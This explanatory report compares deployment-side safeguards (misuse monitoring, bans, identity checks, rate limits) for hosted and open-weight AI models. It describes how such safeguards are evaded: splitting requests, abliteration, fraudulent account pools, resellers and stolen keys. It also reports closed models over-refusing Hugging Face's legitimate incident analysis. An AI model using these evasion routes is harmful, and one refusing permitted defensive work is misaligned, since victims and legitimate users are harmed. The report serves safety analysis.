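# Deployment-side safeguards that have no analogue for open-weight AI models

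## Where a model's protections sit, and why open weights change the comparison

Deployment-side safeguards are the protections a company applies when it runs an AI model for other people. The company watches for misuse, bans accounts, checks who its customers are, limits how much they can use the model and repairs faults it finds. These safeguards provide much of the protection around the strongest AI models, and they all depend on the company controlling access to the model. Some developers, however, publish their models for anyone to download. People who run a downloaded copy on their own machines don't access it through the developer, so these safeguards don't apply to them.

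### Weights, hosted services and self-run copies

In that case, the developer publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training takes a lot of computing power, but running the model can take far less. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of these two downloadable models took 2.1 million processor-hours, yet its weights fill a file of about 65 gigabytes and run on a single data-centre processor. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

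An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the most capable open-weight models. A closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users reach it only through a service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs, which let other software send requests to the model), to downloadable weights and then weights published with the training data and code. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training data and code.

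The operator of a model is whoever runs the computers on which it answers requests, and for an open-weight model that can be the developer, a hosting company or the user. GLM-5.3 has had all three kinds of operator. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, gave it first to vetted security partners, then offered it to customers through an API, and finally published the full weights, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai staff co-wrote. One person can now use GLM-5.3 as a hosted service while another runs their own copy. Hosted use of open-weight models is common. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight in August 2026, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Such rankings don't include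 copies that users run themselves.

### One harmful request, followed through

Some protections are in the weights themselves. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, or keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did both with gpt-oss. Every copy of the model includes these in-weight safeguards. Other protections are in separate software around the model, typically a filter that reads each request or answer and blocks the dangerous ones. A filter that a developer ships with open weights is an attached safeguard, and it works only if the operator turns it on. The operator applies the remaining protections, which require accounts, records and control of the running model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, similarly divides strategies into model-based, scaffolding-based and procedural in *Managing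 risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but it also counts audits and documentation as procedural.

Suppose someone wants to use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against a hospital. On a closed service, they first need an account, which ties them to an email address or a payment card and perhaps to an identity document. A filter on the operator's computers then checks their request. If the request passes, the model may still refuse, and if the model answers, another filter can block the answer. A careful person might split the job into harmless-looking requests and spread them over a week so that no single request triggers a safeguard. But if the operator keeps records, a reviewer can read the week's requests together, recognize the attempt, close the account, alert the police and adjust the filter against others who try the same method.

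Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, and Tse and colleagues point out that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's guardrails by training it further through the provider's interfaces. But an attempt to get past a closed service's safeguards can leave evidence that the provider can act on. When Anthropic discovered in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

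Now suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it alone, which makes them the operator. There is no account to close, and any record of the week sits on their own disk. If the developer shipped a filter, the person can leave it off. Only the model's refusals remain, and the person can reword and repeat a request as often as they like. In tests for the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals with a small number of repeat attempts.

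A more thorough method is to change the weights. Editing a model so that it stops refusing requests is known as "abliteration". CBS News found more than 8,000 models by searching for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, so someone who wants a model without refusals can often download one that has already been edited. The count doesn't measure how much these models are used or how capable they are.

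Harmful knowledge is harder to retrain into a model that never learned it. The UK AI Security Institute, working with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that removing harmful training data resisted malicious retraining over ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. Tse and colleagues caution that a model can still use dangerous material that a user gives it. They also note that attackers need serious computing power and expertise to run and retrain the largest open-weight models. However, one skilled team can strip a model's protections and republish it for people who lack the expertise or patience to do so themselves.

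In an in-between case, the person sends the ransomware request to Z.ai's hosted GLM service. Z.ai can guard that service, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* acknowledges, and can in principle use every measure that a closed service uses. But a ban achieves less here, because someone banned by Z.ai can download the weights, while someone banned from Claude has to find another way into Anthropic's service or a partner's.

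### Why open-weight risk is hard to manage

The ransomware case runs into most of the six difficulties listed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey by 22 researchers. Users can switch off safety tools external to the model. They can also fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples, to remove its refusals or add harmful skills. Copies spread quickly, and nobody can recall them. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had left OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do that for gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading over 3 million times a month.

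Open-weight models also leave nobody able to monitor or moderate all use from a central point. Their supply chain is longer, since a model may be modified several times in different countries, and anyone involved can introduce a fault for which nobody is clearly responsible. Because use is so scattered, researchers struggle to find out how far a model has spread and what people do with it. If misuse of self-run copies rarely comes to light, a shortage of reported cases is weak evidence of safety. Some misuse is detected through the material it produces. Casper and colleagues cite findings that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

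Casper and colleagues include a safeguard in their survey only if it can be applied to an open-weight release and a user cannot trivially disable it. Their example of a failure is an output filter, which does not meet the second condition because anyone running the model can remove it. An account ban would fail the first condition, because it cannot be applied to a copy that users run themselves. The survey does not apply this test to customer checks, misuse monitoring or the withdrawal of models, which it sets aside as nontechnical. The two conditions are worth keeping separate because a better-designed filter might be harder to remove, but no redesign would make a ban reach a computer that the operator does not run.

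The test's result depends on what counts as "trivially". The survey reports that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone the leading safety-training and "unlearning" methods, and that the best tamper resistance independent attackers have confirmed lasts several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an in-weight safeguard can pass the test and still do little more than delay a competent attacker. For other users, the test is too strict. The UK AI Security Institute also describes attached safeguards as trivial to disable, yet it recommends them against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as parts that other developers can build into their products.

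### What open release offers

Many users want to run a model without an outside operator. A clinic that runs its own copy sends no patient data to another company. This privacy also prevents oversight, because the monitoring that might catch the ransomware author on a hosted service works by examining what users type. A self-run copy also gives its users a base that no provider can alter or discontinue. The UK AI Security Institute names this benefit alongside private hosting, but the same permanence rules out a recall. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter whose signatories include Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, adds that customers avoid dependence on a single supplier. It also concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control.

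Open weights also help researchers, because some work on how models function internally requires access to the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a near-frontier model. Groups that could never afford to train a large model can use open weights to adapt one to a minority language or to medical note-taking.

Safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models. Hall recounts that these refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. One incident cannot settle whether open weights help attackers or defenders more overall, and the industry disagrees. The letter's signatories argue that open models strengthen defence. Dario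 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he thinks it at least as likely that broad access to powerful ones will favour attackers. He is most concerned about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a weapon quickly while a defence takes years. Both sides have a commercial interest in the question. Amodei proposes testing all sufficiently capable models before release, which at least would not require anyone to assume in advance which side benefits more.

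### Why anyone asks for a comparison

Companies and governments have started to base decisions on how closed and open models compare. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, covers the case where a rival releases a system with such capabilities without "comparable safeguards". On the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. The institute treats that gap as time for defenders to prepare before today's strongest hacking abilities may become available "without the same safeguards". Both phrases make sense only if two sets of protections can be compared.

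The comparison depends heavily on which safeguards are counted. An assessor who counts only refusal training and filters may find that an open-weight release has everything a closed service has. One who also counts monitoring and bans will find that a self-run copy lacks them, however conscientious its developer was. Tse and colleagues respond that they would treat an open-weight model as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. That adjustment is sensible, but it leaves open how much lower the level should be, which depends on how much misuse the missing safeguards would have prevented.

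The comparison should therefore start with what each safeguard needs in order to work. A ban needs accounts, for instance, and a patch needs control of the running copy. The next question is who besides the original developer could supply these, since a hosting company has accounts too. The comparison then needs a definition of "comparable", which could mean the same measures, the same effect on an attacker, or the same remaining risk. Until someone chooses a definition, we can't tell which measurements would count, or whether anyone can take them on both kinds of model. The last step is to separate the gaps that better research or more time could close from those that follow from publishing the weights at all.

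## What monitoring and account bans do, and what they need

An operator has to notice misuse before acting on it. On a hosted service, software screens requests as they arrive, the operator logs them, reviewers compare conversations, and investigators decide whether to close an account and whom to warn. Each step requires the operator to see or control something.

### From a request to a ban

Operators screen requests and answers while the user waits, often with classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories. They can also monitor the hardware and the model's internal computations, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. All of this requires that the traffic pass through computers the operator controls, in a form the operator's software can read, and that the operator be able to hold back an answer.

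Screening can also limit which models a user can get help from. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher outside the United States who spent weeks in 2026 using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher had to use the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

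The operator then stores each request and answer with the account that made the request. It needs permission to keep these records, which a privacy law or a customer's contract may restrict. Without them, an operator can still block whatever its classifier recognizes at the time, but it cannot search old conversations when it learns of a new threat.

Records let reviewers read an account's conversations together and look for other accounts that belong to the same person. This requires an identifier that stays the same across conversations. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them so that it can act against all the organization's accounts at once.

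People usually have to decide what the records mean. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that an automated system may detect a worrying signal without capturing the intent behind it, so the company has people review the context. These reviewers may dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review, or find that the user has broken the rules. They need access to the conversations, enough expertise to understand them, and often some knowledge of who the user is.

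Investigating a blocked request can uncover activity that blocking alone would miss. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request to Claude for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, to study how it spreads and escapes immunity. The classifier blocked every exchange on the subject, but the application placed the research at a military institute, and Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

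A ban requires control over who can reach the running model. When OpenAI finds a serious enough violation, it aims to revoke the user's access immediately. It may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal, and the reviewer then needs records of what they did.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no baseline, so it is unclear from this figure whether referrals are rising or what share of serious cases they represent. OpenAI plans to report regularly from early 2027.

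Reports of child sexual abuse material are much more numerous and partly automatic. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 12,614 came from software that matched uploads against digital fingerprints of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown material. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports over the same months, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The difference may reflect how many users each company has or what those users upload, so it does not show which company monitors better.

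Stored records also help when an investigation starts elsewhere. In the same half-year, governments made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of users' data, 620 for other account data and 28 in emergencies. If a suspect ran their own model, police would have to find the suspect's computer, which might not have kept a record.

Finally, operators warn each other. OpenAI's investigation of a Cambodian scam operation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later passed further warning signs to other companies and the authorities, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Such warnings help only if the recipient can act on them. If the scammers had written their messages with an open-weight model they ran themselves, WhatsApp could still have closed their WhatsApp accounts, but no AI company could have cut off their access to the model.

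### Why reading conversations together finds more

Many harmful projects consist mostly of requests that look ordinary. Anthropic describes a Russian buyer who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. The buyer's individual requests, which involved price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, looked mundane. Investigators saw the purpose only when they read the requests together, along with briefings in which the buyer described the effort as a way around European trade controls.

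Refusals are also less reliable when users split a harmful project into smaller requests. When an Iranian group asked Claude for openly malicious software, it refused nine out of ten requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the group divided the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. A weapons team in Yemen spread its work over many sessions so that no single one revealed the whole aim. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all.

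Some deception can't be detected even by reading a complete conversation. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. To recognize the fraud, a reviewer had to know how the apps presented the characters and how the company charged for talking to them.

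Weak evidence can add up over many messages, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone developing a weapon, and such people are three times as likely as everyone else to ask a certain type of question. After one such question, the chance that the account is dangerous is still only about 3 in 100,000, which is too low for any operator to ban it. But ten different questions of this type, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by about 59,000 and raise the probability to about 37%. That would still be a poor basis for a ban, but a good reason for a person to read the account's history. Screening one message at a time misses this pattern because it ignores the account's earlier questions.

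The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that each question is independent evidence. A toxicologist asks many questions about toxins for the same innocent reason, so the tenth question adds much less evidence than the first. More text therefore doesn't always show what a user intends. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A few had notable "dual-use" potential, meaning that the same results could be used in medicine or in a weapon.

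### What the published cases and counts can show

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure is the most detailed public evidence of what monitoring finds in biology. Two of its five cases, involving chikungunya and bird flu, triggered the company's classifiers, but the other three largely did not. In one of those three, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity. The classifiers let it through because the proposal focused on weakening a virus.

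In the remaining two cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and had deliberately left most of this research unblocked. The company eventually banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions. Information about the customers gave it grounds to act where the content of their requests was ambiguous. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires evidence of who the user is and some data retention, as well as filters.

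These cases don't establish that anyone was building a biological weapon. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* includes this caveat, but wrongly says that Anthropic described the five cases as evidence of what the models can do, which cannot show that anyone would use them for a weapon. Anthropic's report says this about laboratory-style evaluations, and presents the cases as the real-world evidence that those evaluations lack.

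A ban also can't take back help that the model has already given. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni team, the team had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that works without Claude. Nor can a ban take back methods that have spread to other attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out autonomous cyberattacks. By September 2026 it was seeing the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, and public software reproduced much of it.

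Detection may also come late. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind an Iranian operation that wrote under the names of invented journalists. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI traced nearly 100 articles from the operation that real outlets had published or syndicated since July 2025. The ban could stop further use of those accounts, but the articles had already reached readers.

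The total number of bans is a poor measure of how many dangerous projects Anthropic stopped. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) reported for the previous half-year. The rise could come from more misuse, better detection, more users or a single wave of fake accounts. The total also covers violations of several policies, including the rules on where people may use Claude, and one person can hold many accounts.

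Users appealed about 398,000 times in the same six months, and Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, but that is not the error rate for all bans, because some people with a good case never appeal and operators of fake accounts may open new ones instead of appealing.

OpenAI's threat reports instead count networks of accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A network might contain a few accounts or thousands, and OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it banned in the October 2026 cases, so these figures can't be used to rank the two companies.

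Both companies also choose which cases to publish, and neither can count the misuse it missed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that oversight of a closed service works. Still, the cases are good evidence that an operator with records can discover and interrupt projects that nobody outside would have known about. CBS News attributes the biological disclosure partly to the fact that Claude runs on a system its developer oversees. It contrasts this with a test of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Researchers at the security company Mindgard spent a week getting past the model's safeguards and obtained bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents. Someone could do the same on their own hardware without Moonshot ever knowing.

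### How many accounts a harmful project would need

Bans can create a lot of work for an attacker. As a simplified example, suppose a project takes Q harmful requests, the operator flags each one with probability p, and the first flag on an account brings a ban. The attacker opens a new account after each ban. An account lasts 1/p requests on average, so the project needs about Q × p accounts. If Q is 200 and p is 0.2, an account lasts about five requests, and the attacker needs about 40 accounts. If the attacker runs their own copy of the model, p is zero and they need no account.

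The example assumes that every request is equally likely to be flagged, whatever came before it, and that a ban takes effect immediately. It also assumes that the person still gets the answer to the flagged request. If the flag blocks the answer and the person has to ask again, getting 200 answers takes about 250 attempts and uses up about 50 accounts. The example also assumes that the operator doesn't recognize the person when they return. If the operator can link their accounts, it may close several at once after a single flag, and a person who buys 40 accounts in advance could lose them all.

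The result is very sensitive to p. At 0.2, the chance of finishing all 200 requests on one account is practically zero. At 0.01, the person should expect about two bans and has a 13% chance of avoiding any. At 0.001, the chance of finishing without a ban is 82%. Dividing a project into harmless-looking parts lowers p into this range. Reviewing the account's history raises p again, and because each request adds evidence, p keeps rising as the project goes on.

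An operator can't simply make its classifier flag more requests, because it would wrongly ban more ordinary users. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand and the operator bans on the first flag, a user who makes 200 harmless requests has about an 18% chance of losing their account. Having a human review each flag before a ban avoids many of these mistakes but gives a real attacker more time. An estimate of how well bans stop attackers should therefore use the chance that a request leads to a timely ban, which may be much lower than the chance that the classifier flags it.

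Some attackers can also get forty accounts more easily than others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers partly by their money, their infrastructure and how long they are prepared to work. A lone attacker short of all three might give up after the second ban, but a large company would not. Anthropic found that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts for "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers. When Anthropic banned that pool, the operators quickly moved to another. At the campaign's peak, they sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Identity checks can prolong the effect of a ban by making each new account harder to get, but an attacker of this size can absorb a lot of extra cost.

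The example also omits the option of leaving the service. With a hosted open-weight model, the person needs at most one account, because they can download the weights after a ban. On a closed service, the 40 accounts matter only if the person needs help that no downloadable model can give, since otherwise they could avoid the bans by using an open-weight model from the start.

Some attackers seem to think closed models are worth the trouble. The people behind the chikungunya platform kept returning to Claude after Anthropic banned them, even though they had set up their software to send blocked requests to more permissive models. Others switch models when a safeguard gets in their way. Z.ai gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and turned to Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. A strong safeguard on one model can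 therefore send some attackers to the next-best model instead of stopping them.

### What the operator of a closed model cannot see

A fair comparison has to include the gaps in closed models' safeguards. The most obvious is that banned users come back. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform and worked with partners to take down its network, the operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through new subscriptions under different identities. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a covert influence operation, probably from Russia, had returned after an earlier ban.

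Resellers make it difficult to tell who is using an account. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Reading an account's conversations together works because they normally come from one person or team. With a reseller, the reviewer may mistake several innocent projects for one suspicious project, or miss a dangerous project among the rest. Banning the account stops all of these customers for a while but doesn't identify any of them.

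Stolen access creates similar confusion about who is responsible. Criminals who broke into several companies' systems found API keys for Claude and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In the records, the activity appeared to come from the legitimate customer whose key they had stolen.

Resale also happens on a much larger scale. Since it first publicly disclosed distillation campaigns in February 2026, Anthropic has identified campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers, which typically used networks of fraudulent accounts. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 such accounts, an average of about 56 requests per account. At that volume, many of the accounts might have looked like ordinary users if Anthropic had examined them individually.

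Agreements with legitimate customers also limit what an operator can monitor. Under "zero data retention", the operator agrees not to keep a customer's requests and answers after processing them. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. The operator can still screen messages in transit and end the customer's access, but it cannot review past conversations. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Investigators could read more of what its developers did, because the developers did some of their own work through accounts outside that arrangement. Even after the bans, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

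A closed model can also run inside a cloud environment that a customer controls. If the developer can't see the requests and answers, the cloud company or the customer would have to monitor them, although the developer may still be able to withdraw the model. This use has less oversight than an ordinary chat account but more than a copy that users run themselves, because someone other than the user can still turn off access. An assessor who treats "closed" and "open" models as two uniform groups would miss these differences in oversight.

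Finally, each operator sees only its own part of a project. Attackers may use different models at different stages, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's part in the design work. But the ban had no effect on the finished platform, which runs on a local model inside the agency's own system.

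## What identity checks and rate limits do, and what they need

A ban works only if the banned person finds it hard to come back. If opening a new account takes only an email address and a few minutes, an operator that wants its bans to last has to find out who its customers are. Banks call this "know your customer" and check people's identities before opening accounts. AI companies now run similar checks, mainly before giving access to the abilities they consider most dangerous. They also use rate limits, which restrict how much each customer can use a model in a given period.

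### How a know-your-customer check works

Anthropic and OpenAI both run such checks for cybersecurity professionals. Anthropic first verifies an applicant's identity. Individuals must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Scans, digital IDs and student cards aren't accepted. An organization must also give its legal name, address and business registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents. Anthropic requires these checks only in a few situations, so the holder of an ordinary Claude account may never have had their identity checked.

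Checking a passport reveals little about what an applicant plans to do, so applicants also describe their security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists what the company considers, including who the work is ultimately for and whether someone could divert the access or compel the applicant to share it. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

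Anthropic then assigns one of three levels of access. Individuals can get only Defense Access. Organizations can also apply for Red Team Access (a red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) or Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access in depth with the US government.

The next step ties the permission to particular accounts. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that an administrator has to assign the permission to specific workspaces, and that it takes effect only there. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak, its equivalent programme, to sign up with a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the account holder is present, and it forbids customers to share or resell their access. Such measures make stolen or borrowed access less useful. The criminals who used a Claude customer's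 stolen API key for three weeks would have lost access sooner under the current rules for Defense Access, which make keys expire every seven days. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to stop using API keys altogether by 15 December 2026.

The operator keeps reviewing customers after approving them. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access, and by default it keeps approved customers' data to watch for misuse. This review depends on the hosting company's systems. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers Claude but does not yet support human review of automated warnings, so Anthropic restricts the programme there.

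The assessment of purpose is probably the easiest step to pass by lying. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were real scientists, and a document check would have confirmed that. Someone still has to assess purpose outside the conversation, because a model can't verify users' claims about themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models reports that Mythos accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5. On a hosted service, an identity check can make up for this weakness. Someone running their own copy of a model can claim to be an authorized tester, and there is no operator to ask for proof.

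### What it costs to replace a banned account

In the previous section's example, an attacker needed about 40 accounts to make 200 harmful requests. Suppose an anonymous account costs $5, counting the attacker's time, so the 40 accounts cost $200. If every account needs a verified identity, the attacker might have to pay someone to lend a passport, appear in a selfie and hand over a hardware key. At an invented price of $500 per identity, the 40 accounts cost $20,000.

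The check also takes time. Anthropic aims to answer applications to its cyber programme within seven business days, so 40 applications made one after another could take 280 business days, more than a year. An attacker could send them all at once, but would then need 40 willing people from the start. The operator might also notice that the applications were similar.

These figures depend on identities being scarce. Identities may be scarce for a lone attacker, but less so for a company with hundreds of employees or a reseller who recruits strangers online. The calculation also covers only the abilities that require passing the check. Someone who fails to get vetted access can still open an ordinary account or use an open-weight model.

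### One model with two levels of safeguards

An operator that knows who its customers are can apply different safeguards to different customers. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released together in September 2026, have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos directly. The two differ in what happens to certain requests on the way to the model.

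Anthropic's software redirects a Fable user's request to one of its Opus models if the user wants help with penetration testing (trial attacks on a system), writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), scanning compiled programs for weaknesses, or research and development in the life sciences. Users can still ask Fable to look for flaws in source code, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic relaxes some of these restrictions in Mythos for people whose work requires it. For example, a vetted biologist gets the biology safeguards meant for professional research, while all the other safeguards stay on.

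Anthropic first used this arrangement in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer pair that also shares one underlying model. The restrictions measurably reduce performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic says its safeguards probably lowered Fable's score, because weaker models completed the tasks on which the safeguards intervened.

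OpenAI restricts the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the model after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Ordinary users and customers in Daybreak Blue, the lower of the Daybreak programme's two tiers, now get Astra with standard safeguards. Only customers in Daybreak Red, which OpenAI generally reserves for organizations, can get a version that refuses less. They have to turn it on, so a security team can keep standard safeguards for its routine work.

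OpenAI also offers vetted customers separately trained models, and its tests show that changing the software around a model may not be enough. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often models complete advanced hacking requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards on. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model, but this raised the figure only to 2.0%, so most of the refusals on this test must have come from the model's own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The test is OpenAI's own and consists of unusually sensitive requests, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work.

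Neither method works for an open-weight release. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.1, it would also be publishing Mythos 5.1, because the filters that separate them run on computers Anthropic or its partners control. A developer could instead publish a model trained to refuse and keep a more permissive one on its own service. The published model would lack any extra skills the permissive one has, but users could still remove its refusals. In either case, a developer can't give a hospital's security team more help than a ransomware gang if both have downloaded the same file.

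### Why defenders need different safeguards

One reason for operators to vet users is that safeguards can block legitimate users as well as attackers. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. A defender has to study malicious code to learn what it did, and may need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

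Companies can reduce the problem by making their classifiers more precise. Anthropic expects its updated cyber safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's did. But it also chose a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, and it accepts that its classifiers will still block some harmless work.

Hugging Face encountered this problem when it investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The intruders used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests,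 which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Nobody has compared GLM's work with what an unblocked closed model would have produced, but OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already containing the attack and reconstructing it with open models when the two companies' teams made contact.

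Vetted access might have prevented the refusals, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. A programme that aims to answer in seven business days can't help someone who needs a model the same day. Approved customers who use Claude through another company's cloud wait about five more business days for Mythos. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before an incident.

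A vetted account would also have left a confidentiality problem. The attack log referred to stolen credentials, and running GLM locally kept them inside Hugging Face's own systems. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, with exemptions for some customers. It is also introducing a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. This would reduce the conflict between privacy and monitoring, but a hosted model still has to receive the data to analyse it.

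Hugging Face's experience shows that a fair comparison has to count blocked defenders as a drawback of safeguards on hosted models, though the company does not treat it as an argument against those safeguards. Vetting reduces the problem only for the people it admits. Mythos 5.1, for instance, was available only to a set of US organizations at its release in September. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes the related point that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. With open weights, nobody makes that choice, so a small security firm abroad, a large American one, and the people attacking them can all use the same model.

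### Which harms rate limits slow

Identity checks restrict who can use a model, and rate limits restrict how much each customer can use it. An operator can limit requests per minute, tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) or the number of agents a customer runs at once. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A request limit slows someone who tries thousands of wordings of the same request, a token limit slows long projects, and a limit on simultaneous agents keeps a customer from attacking many targets at once.

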